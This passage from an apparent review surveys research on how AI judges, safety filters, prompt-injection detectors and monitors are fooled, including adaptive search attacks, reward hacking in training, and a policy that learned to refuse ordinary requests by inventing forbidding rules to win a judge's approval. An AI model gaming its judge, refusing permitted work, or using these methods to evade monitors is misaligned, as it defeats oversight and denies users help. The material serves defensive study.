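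*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest to attack AI agents. Reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. More capable agents were somewhat less vulnerable overall, but there were so many exceptions that the researchers saw little or no consistent relationship between capability and robustness.

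### Persuasion and search

Panfilov and colleagues found that a target model is strongly protected when it is more capable than its attacker, while most of the other studies found that greater size or ability protects targets inconsistently. Some of the difference is due to the models and tests, but much of it probably comes from how the attackers worked.

The attackers in the study by Panfilov and colleagues relied mainly on persuasion. They had at most 25 attempts to write something the target would accept. That takes some understanding of the target, and weak models are bad at it. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, than in science and mathematics. This is consistent with social skill being the cause, but doesn't prove it.

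An attacker that searches needs less understanding, because it can generate many candidates, get feedback on each, and keep whatever works better without knowing why. The calculated attack that Howe and colleagues used is a short mathematical procedure. It can't answer exam questions, so it can't be ranked by general ability, yet it fooled some language models almost every time.

The two approaches overlap. Of the four methods Panfilov and colleagues tested, the most successful across large capability gaps used search, exploring several rewrites at once and dropping the unpromising ones. In another test, they changed the model that scored the attacker's drafts. A better scorer raised the success rate when the attacker could use only its top-ranked draft. When the attacker could use all 25, the choice of scorer made almost no difference, because the attacker no longer had to pick the best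 draft.

Their forecast for human attackers therefore applies to about 25 attempts. If attempts were independent, an 11% chance of success within 25 attempts would imply about 0.5% per attempt, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. Errors cluster, so the real figure for 1,000 attempts would be lower, but the protection a target gets from being more capable than its attacker clearly depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

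*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) found that, with the same number of queries, a model attacking another model succeeded more often when it saw the result of each attempt before making the next than when it made every attempt independently. The advantage grew with the number of queries.

The same OpenAI study also tested prompt injection against AI agents. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human testers when it wrote an attack in one attempt, and better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained specifically to attack, succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the human testers, and found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. This training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve might miss such a case, where training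 makes a model much better at attacking than its general ability would suggest. But GPT-Red was not a weak model, so its results don't show how much such training could improve a weak model's attacks.

In a search, a more capable attacker can still propose better candidates, and a larger target can make some searches slower and less successful. But an attacker that searches depends less on being more capable than its target. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that recent Claude models resisted deceptive framing much better than repeated, adaptive search.

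Defenders can also use search. OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training, and Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 as the company's most robust model against prompt injection at the time. They plan to keep training stronger attackers and defenders against each other, and write that robustness "remains far from solved".

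## Small models trained against larger judges

Unlike the attackers in those experiments, a model in ordinary training does not set out to break its judge, but reinforcement learning still amounts to a long search for whatever the judge scores highly. Several studies have trained small models against larger judges and compared the judges' scores with the truth.

### How training finds a judge's errors

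Training against a judge reinforces the answers that the judge scores above the average for a problem. Several of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which takes a group of answers to the same problem, usually eight. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the spread of scores in the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*, and GRPO adjusts the model being trained in proportion to it.

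Suppose the judge scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0. Out of eight answers, it accepts two correct ones and one wrong one. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about 1.2, and each rejected one about −0.7, so the wrong answer is reinforced as strongly as each correct one. If that kind of wrong answer is easier for the policy to produce than a correct solution, the policy will produce more of them in later rounds and collect more reward.

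A simple formula shows where the reward can come from. If the policy is right with probability *a*, and the judge accepts a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

share accepted = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Training can raise the share accepted by raising *a*, *t* or *f*. A small model may be slow to raise *a*, since it must learn to solve more problems, and *t* is usually high already, so *f*, the false acceptance rate, often has the most room to grow. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) points out that the share accepted can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most 1 − *a*. A policy that is right 20% of the time could gain up to 80 percentage points of undeserved acceptance, compared with at most 10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

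### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimized a policy against an imitation. The policy's score from that imitation kept rising, while its score from the original rose at first and then fell.

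The simplest kind of optimization they studied writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, true quality followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's ordinary ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the judge's errors reduce that rate. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). Halving β would therefore double both the distance the policy could move before quality fell and the best quality it reached.

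Larger reward models led to better true scores. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected, as a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model. But the reward models in the 2022 study ranged from far smaller than the main policy to only two and a half times its size, so the results are little evidence about judges much larger than the policy.

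### Judges up to sixteen times larger

Wang's study, the source of the picture-counting example, gave the judges larger leads over the policies. It trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic against eight frozen judges, in twelve policy-judge pairings. The table gives each judge's false acceptance rate before training and late in training (steps 101 to 150), and the policy's accuracy on 200 new problems before training and at step 150.

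| Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | False acceptance | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3.1 times | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6.3 times | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.5 times | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5 billion | Llama, 3 billion | 6.6 times | 45% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
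| 0.5 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 16.4 times | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5 billion | OLMo, 1 billion | 3.0 times | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5 billion | OLMo, 7 billion | 14.9 times | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.0 times | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.0 times | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.9 times | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
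| 1.5 billion | Llama, 3 billion | 2.1 times | 54% → 91% | 61% → 44% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.4 times | 55% → 99% | 61% → 47% |

Every judge became much worse at rejecting the policy's wrong answers. The best judge, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, accepted about half of them, and the OLMo judge of the same size accepted nearly nine in ten. The policy's accuracy stayed flat when it was trained against the best judge but collapsed when it was trained against the worst.

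The problem would have been hard to notice during training. Scores rose, and the share of correct training answers also rose in eleven of the twelve pairings. For the smaller policy, this share typically rose from about 22% to between 29% and 47%. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random attempts came to resemble its single most likely answer. That answer was correct more often than a random attempt, but it hardly improved during training.

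Accuracy might also have stayed flat because the training recipe was poor. To test this, Wang repeated the recipe with a reward for correct answers instead of the judge's score. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 new problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges do seem to be why it failed to improve earlier. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Its flat accuracy under the best judge is therefore not evidence against that judge. But its accuracy was still 32% with this reward, so its falls to 2%, 9% and 11% were probably caused by the judges. Wang did only two of these control runs for each policy.

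Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluently written and contained ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 220, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies had not learned to pad their work. A few were correct answers that the answer-checking program had misread. This happened most often with the larger policy and the best judge, so the final false acceptance rate for that pair should be roughly 50% instead of 54%.

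### Judge quality or capability gap

Under the *gap account*, how quickly and how badly training corrupts a judge's verdicts depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy. Under the rival *judge account*, it depends on the judge's own quality, whatever policy it is judging. If the gap account is right, developers can stay safe by keeping the judge far enough ahead, but if the judge account is right, a mediocre judge will fail even against a very weak policy.

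Wang tried to separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of the capability gap between judge and policy. Wang measured quality as the chance that, before training, the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The capability gap was the logit of this chance minus the logit of the policy's accuracy. Wang then compared policy-judge pairings in which the weaker judge had the larger gap over its policy. In the table below, "depth" is the drop in the judge's correct-rejection rate as a share of its initial rate. For example, if false acceptance rises from 16% to 47%, correct rejection falls from 84% to 53%, and the depth is 31/84, or 0.37.

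| Pairing | Capability gap | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Average depth, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5-billion policy, Qwen2.5 3-billion judge | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5-billion policy, Qwen2.5 7-billion judge | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5-billion policy, Qwen2.5 1.5-billion judge | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5-billion policy, Qwen2.5 3-billion judge | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The gap account predicts that the first pairing will hold out at least as long as the second, and the third at least as long as the fourth, but the opposite happened both times. Across all twelve pairings, final depth correlated negatively with judge quality (−0.69, interval −0.94 to −0.14), while its correlation with the gap was weaker and could have been zero.

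This favors the judge account but doesn't settle the question. There were only two policies, so the gap is always the judge's quality on the logit scale minus one of two constants. The gap and the judge's quality therefore rise and fall together across most of the pairings, and the difference between their correlations could be anywhere from −0.95 to zero. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they provide less information than twelve independent experiments would. Both comparisons in the table are between the smaller policy and the larger one, and something else about the smaller policy might have made its judges fail sooner.

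The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, the setting where the gap account originated. Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics against a frozen, smaller Flash Lite model. The policy started slightly below the judge on these problems and soon overtook it. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell, and this happened faster when the researchers weakened the judge. But weakening a judge reduces both its quality and its lead over the policy, so both accounts predict that result. Both also predict Wang's finding that the larger judge in each family lost less. A better test would train many policies of different abilities against the same judge.

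### Wrong answers that also fool larger judges

Zhou tested whether a stronger judge that took no part in training could catch these errors in the finished policy's answers. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered arithmetic problems, judged its own answers and trained on the results. The answer format left no room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct. Other judges then scored its wrong answers.

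| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, 4 billion | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4-billion, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The larger Qwen3 judges accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but even the one with 14 billion parameters accepted about three quarters of them. Requiring judges from three model families to agree helped more, but still let through over half of the wrong answers.

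Changing the judge's procedure worked much better than using a larger judge. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution while looking at the policy's answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. It could solve about 93% of these problems alone, but seeing a plausible answer usually stopped it from using that ability.

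A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. When Zhou used this procedure to supply the training reward, the false acceptance rate stayed at zero. General ability helps such a judge, because solving more problems lowers its maximum false acceptance rate. But the method needs tasks that the judge can solve itself and answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays, since two good essays on the same subject will not match.

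### Judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on open-ended requests with no single correct answer. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. It scored replies from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. These Qwen3 models became the judges for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

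Most policies trained against judges that gave a score immediately eventually earned the maximum score from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell, much as in the 2022 experiments. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but all the policies showed severe reward hacking by the end. This happened even when the judge had 14 billion parameters and the policy had 4 billion. Giving that judge a detailed list of criteria for each request improved its agreement with gpt-oss-120b but did not prevent the reward hacking.

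Other judges wrote out their reasoning first, and the results initially looked much better. Policies trained against these judges also scored increasingly well with gpt-oss-120b, improving especially fast after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained against a reasoning judge half its size, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. In all of the more than 100 replies the researchers read, it refused the request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added an assessment praising its own refusal.

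The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which had no role in the training. GPT-4.1 is a standard judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of replies instead of scoring them one at a time, scored 86.2% on difficult general requests, almost equal to o3. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this kind of reply, but the model still failed to detect it.

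The success against gpt-oss-120b is less surprising than the success against GPT-4.1, because the training judge had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Policies trained against reasoning judges that were not trained on that reasoning fooled only those judges. The other two policies also scored much lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy. The result shows that a small policy can find a trick that works on stronger models without training against them, though not that it always will. A good score from a stronger judge may therefore be a sign that the policy has learned to fool it.

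Longer reasoning by the judge led to higher policy scores from gpt-oss-120b, the measure the researchers had chosen. Policies trained against judges that averaged 982 tokens of reasoning scored higher than those trained against judges that averaged 43 or 200. But at least one of the highest-scoring policies was the one that refused to write essays.

### Better policies from judges with flaws

Larger judges can still be worth using. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes from Reddit then compared the finished stories to give the policies Elo ratings.

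Across the 16 combinations of judge and policy, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for the policy when the judge answered directly and 116 when it reasoned first. A lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 points under a direct-answering judge of its own size and at 1,719 under one with 14 billion.

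These results are compatible with the failures above. A better judge makes fewer mistakes on the ordinary answers a policy writes early in training, so the policy can improve more before it reaches answers that the judge misjudges. In the 2022 formula, a smaller β raises the peak of the curve and moves it further out, but quality still falls eventually. Most of Raychev and colleagues' runs lasted about 460 steps, so the policies may not have had time to find the judges' worst flaws. The Llama policy that learned to refuse requests needed considerably longer.

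Even at the policy's best point, 94% of the stories in one pairing began with the same line. The ratings came from another model, which the policies might have learned to fool, and no human readers checked the stories. The figures per doubling summarize these runs and do not predict the effect of another doubling.

One comparison gives some support to the gap account. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of four sizes against the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest were still near their best when training ended. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, and its stories then got worse. The larger policies may have found the judge's flaws sooner. However, under a judge that answered directly, larger policies wrote better stories.

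A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was again a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. The reasoning judges agreed with the 32-billion-parameter model more often than the direct judges did, yet the direct judges trained policies that peaked higher in seven of eight comparisons. A reasoning judge that was right 79% of the time also trained a better policy than a later version that was right 82% of the time.

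### Which flaws a policy finds

A flaw in a judge matters only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Exposure is the number of worthless answers of one type that earn a reward at each training step. They planted 14 types of worthless answer, such as an unsupported claim to be correct, and trained the policy against seven judges, all of which had reference answers.

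In one experiment, the judge accepted one type of worthless answer 90% of the time and another 61% of the time, but the policy wrote the second type several times as often. Suppose it wrote the first in 0.75% of its answers and the second in 3%. With 256 answers per step, the first type would have an exposure of 256 × 0.0075 × 0.90, or about 1.7, and the second 256 × 0.03 × 0.61, or about 4.7. The second should therefore take hold first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it, and it did in both runs.

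In each of the 12 main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, exposure identified the flaw it exploited first. The judge's false acceptance rate alone identified it in 6 runs, and the type's share of the policy's answers alone in 2. A flaw typically took hold after the policy had collected a few hundred rewards for it, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. Exposure did not predict what happened next. In some runs, the policy later switched to a type that the judge accepted more often. Once most answers in a group exploit the same flaw, only an answer that the judge accepts even more often can beat the group's average.

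All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the policy originally solved in only one or two of eight attempts. On easier problems it never exploited a flaw, even when the exposure was high. The advantage that GRPO gives an accepted answer explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

An answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, the judge also accepts several correct solutions, which makes the worthless answer's advantage smaller. In these runs, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, though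 the two sets of problems came from different sources, which may explain some of the difference. If the pattern holds more widely, a judge is most at risk on tasks the policy has not yet mastered, which are presumably the ones developers most want to teach it.

A judge's size was a poor guide to whether it could be exploited. No policy exploited the half-billion-parameter judge, a specialist that checks whether two answers match. Against it, even a type of worthless answer that made up 4% of the policy's answers would have an exposure of only about 0.04. A general-purpose judge with 7 billion parameters accepted two of the types on 69% and 86% of problems, and policies exploited both. A general-purpose model with 35 billion parameters accepted a single meaningless symbol as correct on 85% of problems. But a newer one with 27 billion parameters accepted each type on at most 1.5% of problems,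 so general-purpose judges can also resist these answers.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked a range of judges directly and also found no clear relationship between a judge's power and its resistance to attack. Attacks succeeded least often against a specialist judge with 13 billion parameters, and models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage.

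Lyu and colleagues had to plant flaws in their policies, so their experiments show what happens once a policy has a flaw, but not how often it would develop one. Wang didn't need to plant any, because the judges accepted enough of the policies' ordinary wrong answers. Early in training, the smaller policy was right about 23% of the time, and the best judge accepted 80% of its correct answers and 16% of its wrong ones. Out of 64 answers per step, the judge therefore accepted about 12 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. These wrong answers were too varied to count as one flaw, but there were enough of them for training to reinforce from the first step. The specialist's resistance to meaningless answers doesn't show that it could have handled this task, since it had reference answers and Wang's judges did not.

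### Repairing the judge

Developers can also use training to find a judge's flaws before other models exploit them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker with 8 billion parameters to write replies that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low, which suggests that the first model made a mistake. The attacker worked against reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human reviewers confirmed that the reply with the higher score was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The largest reward model, more than 40 times the attacker's size, gave high scores to text with no punctuation.

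Ordinary training was much less effective at finding such replies. A policy trained for three times as long as was useful fooled the same reward models in only 18% to 24% of cases. The optimizer's objective apparently mattered more here than the difference in size between the targets.

The researchers then trained new 8-billion-parameter reward models on the original data plus about 1,000 of the attacker's replies, marked as bad. They attacked the new models, added the successful replies to the training data and trained again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could train against the repaired models for two to three times as many steps before quality fell below its starting level. The policies' best quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that training became safer to continue. The method took about three times as much computation as ordinary training,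 and adding many more than 1,000 bad replies made the results worse.

The repair misses flaws that both reward models share, because the attacker earns its reward from replies on which the two disagree. Bukharin and colleagues found that successful attacks transferred little or not at all from one reward model to another, as one would expect from a method that looks for disagreements. The wrong answers in Zhou's experiment exploited shared flaws, since judges from three families agreed in accepting more than half of them.

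## Filters and monitors in real products

Attacking a commercial product is harder than fooling a judge in training, where a policy can submit thousands of answers with no penalty for failing. The company may not reveal what its filters flagged, and it can ban people who keep trying. A harmful request may also have to get past a filter on what users type, the model's safety training, and a filter on what the model writes.

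Cutting off an attacker early can greatly reduce their chance of success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached about 99% with a hundred, so the model's errors must have clustered.) But banning accounts is less useful against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because the attacker's text arrives in an email or on a web page and the account belongs to the victim.

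### Twelve published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses for language models with attacks adapted to each defense. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from static tests or general-purpose attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from the reported 2% to 96%. For Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, it reached 100%.

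Four of the defenses were detectors that screen text for attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. Model Armor is a Google product whose design is not public. The researchers tested all four on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. A language model wrote an injection, received the detector's verdict and confidence score, and tried again, for up to 800 queries. The table gives the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

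| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The detectors slowed attacks, but only PIGuard stopped more than a tenth of them, and it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. The results also depended on the agent. With GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and between 49% and 81% of the time with one.

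The BERT-based detectors were far less capable than the agents they protected, so these results are weak evidence about what a more capable detector could do. The attacker also had feedback that a product would rarely give.

A contest for human attackers came closer to real conditions. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defenses. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Collectively, they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, people collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, so the perfect score partly reflects how many people were trying.

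Most individual submissions failed, which matters if a company bans people after a few failures. One of the defenses, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. In a challenge with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. These rates also depend on who was trying. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard, though PromptGuard is unlikely to have made the agent easier to fool. The automated search got past MELON in 89% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

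### The limit that false alarms set

A stricter filter also blocks more harmless messages, and a product receives far more of those than attacks. Suppose 100 of a million daily messages are attacks. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate blocks about 10,000 harmless messages a day. Even if it catches 90 of the attacks, fewer than 1% of the messages it blocks are attacks.

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace notes. A detector that reads such a note out of context can't block it without also blocking many genuine notes.

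The false alarm rate can also be much higher in use than in testing. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built a detector from harmless examples alone, so it flags whatever looks unusual. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms on familiar kinds of text gave between 12% and 92% on harmless text from two unfamiliar sources, depending on the model being monitored. Recalibrating with a small labeled sample reduced this to 4.1% at most. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold, and the detector will then miss more harmful content.

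On a fixed collection of examples, this detector gave a harmful example a higher score than a harmless one about 94% of the time when it monitored an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues then ran an adaptive jailbreak on 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on 49 of them, and the detector flagged none. The attack searched only for ways to stop the model from refusing and never used the detector's score, so an attacker who also targeted the detector should do at least as well. The researchers therefore explicitly do not claim that their detector withstands adaptive attacks, a caution that was rare among the inventors of the broken image detectors.

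### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have a much better record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then use it to generate large amounts of training data. They train one classifier to check what the user writes and another to check the model's reply as it appears. If an attacker asks for a reply in a form that the second classifier doesn't recognize, the first may detect the attempt. The developers also train on large collections of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new type of attack appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new training data.

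*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presents a successor to an earlier output classifier, which read replies in isolation and so had weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The new classifier reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This gives the evaluator more information, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger model.

Reading every conversation this way takes a lot of computation, so a lightweight classifier screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more computation. For example, if the first classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange and the second uses 50 but sees only 1% of exchanges, the average is 1.5 units instead of 50. The system also uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal values. Together these changes reduced the computation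 to one fortieth of what the new classifier would need if it read everything.

This arrangement has a weakness in principle, because the stronger classifier never receives an attack that the lightweight one classifies as harmless. Making the second stage stronger therefore can't make up for what the first stage misses. Developers can partly compensate by making the first stage very sensitive, since a false alarm there only adds some computation.

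The system refused 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false alarm rate should be at most about 0.05%. In the example of a million messages, the system would block at most about 500 harmless ones instead of 10,000.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, about one person's working year. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on many forbidden requests. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as a model without the classifiers would give. This is a strong result for a filter that rarely interferes with ordinary use, but Anthropic tested its own product, an attack that answered only some of the eight questions would not have counted as a breach, and a determined group could spend more than 1,700 hours.

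### The effort needed to get past current safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of government testing of several companies' models. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025). They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

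In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's findings, Xander Davies of the institute attributes the improvement to targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers and extra training, and not to the large gains in model capability over those two years. The effort needed to break safeguards also varied a lot between subjects, companies and levels of access. Breaking one model's safeguards on biological misuse, a narrow category, took the testers about five hours.

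This is some evidence against relying on general ability for protection, although Panfilov and colleagues found that general ability protected targets well against persuasion when the number of attempts was limited. The institute's testers are experts who can spend hours on each model, so they resemble persistent attackers more than casual ones, and a filter that takes an expert five hours to defeat may stop nearly everyone else.

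A single bypass can still have large consequences. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) mention in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, following a report of a possible way around its safeguards.

### A key the attacker lacks

Aremu and colleagues try to make a monitor unpredictable instead of more capable. Many companies use filters that anyone can download, so an attacker can test attacks on a private copy until one works, without the company seeing the failed attempts.

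Their method depends on a secret key, which the company uses to generate a random direction *w* in the space of the model's activations (the internal values it computes for each token). The company then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point toward *w* when it writes something harmful and away from *w* otherwise. If *h* is the activation for a token, the monitor calculates

similarity = (*h* · *w*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*w*‖)

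It averages this over the reply, giving more weight to later tokens, and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. The attacker may know the method and have the original model, but does not have the key.

The researchers set the threshold to give 1% false alarms and simulated an attacker who trains a copy of the monitor with a different key and searches for attacks that fool the copy. The real monitor missed 37% of the harmful replies these attacks produced. Under similar attacks, two widely used open classifiers with 8 billion parameters each missed 79% and 85%. An ordinary probe that used the same training data and the same layers of the model, but no key, missed 93%, because an attacker who trains another probe ends up with nearly the same one.

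A monitor that misses 37% of harmful replies is still not very good. It also missed 34% to 68% in attacks that didn't target it, depending on the type of attack. So the key limits what an attacker gains by practicing on a copy, but it doesn't make the monitor accurate. The changes to the model also lowered its scores on some benchmarks by up to 2.2 percentage points.

The results also depend on the attacker never learning the real monitor's verdicts. A company that blocks replies or bans accounts reveals some of them, while one that keeps them secret can only investigate afterward. Data Sentinel, a detector that also relied on a secret, was one of the 12 defenses Nasr and colleagues attacked. Their attack received feedback from the detector and got past it every time.

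### Limits on what an agent may do

Another approach is to restrict what an agent can do, without judging whether a text is malicious. Progent is a program that checks each action an agent tries to take, such as sending a payment, against a set of rules, and blocks any action the rules don't permit. An attacker who completely fools the agent can still do harm only through permitted actions. Like a proof checker, the program that applies the rules has no general ability.

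Nasr and colleagues excluded a related group of defenses from their tests. In those systems, the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, so the attacks would have failed in most of the test scenarios. Nasr and colleagues add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers had tested most defenses of this kind mainly on fixed attacks, as they had the filters that later failed. They wrote a procedure for adaptive tests and did a first run on Progent, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent and a selection of AgentDojo tasks in three applications. Injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The team then attacked the most obvious weak point, a language model that writes Progent's rules and can extend them during a task. This adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of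 the time.

The attack aimed at the model that writes the rules may have done worse than the standard attack because it was poorly designed. It disguised the harmful action as routine to persuade that model, which probably made the agent less likely to carry out the action. The researchers wrote the attack by hand, tried only that one type, and used a weak agent that ignored every injection in one of the three applications. They also work for a company that builds tools of this kind. They describe the result as consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to defeat than detectors, but not as proof.

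With this kind of protection, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Some tasks don't fit the approach well because untrusted text has to determine the action, as when an agent adds meetings to a calendar from incoming emails. Rules about actions also can't prevent harm that lies in the text itself, such as a misleading summary.

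### A failure that nobody designed

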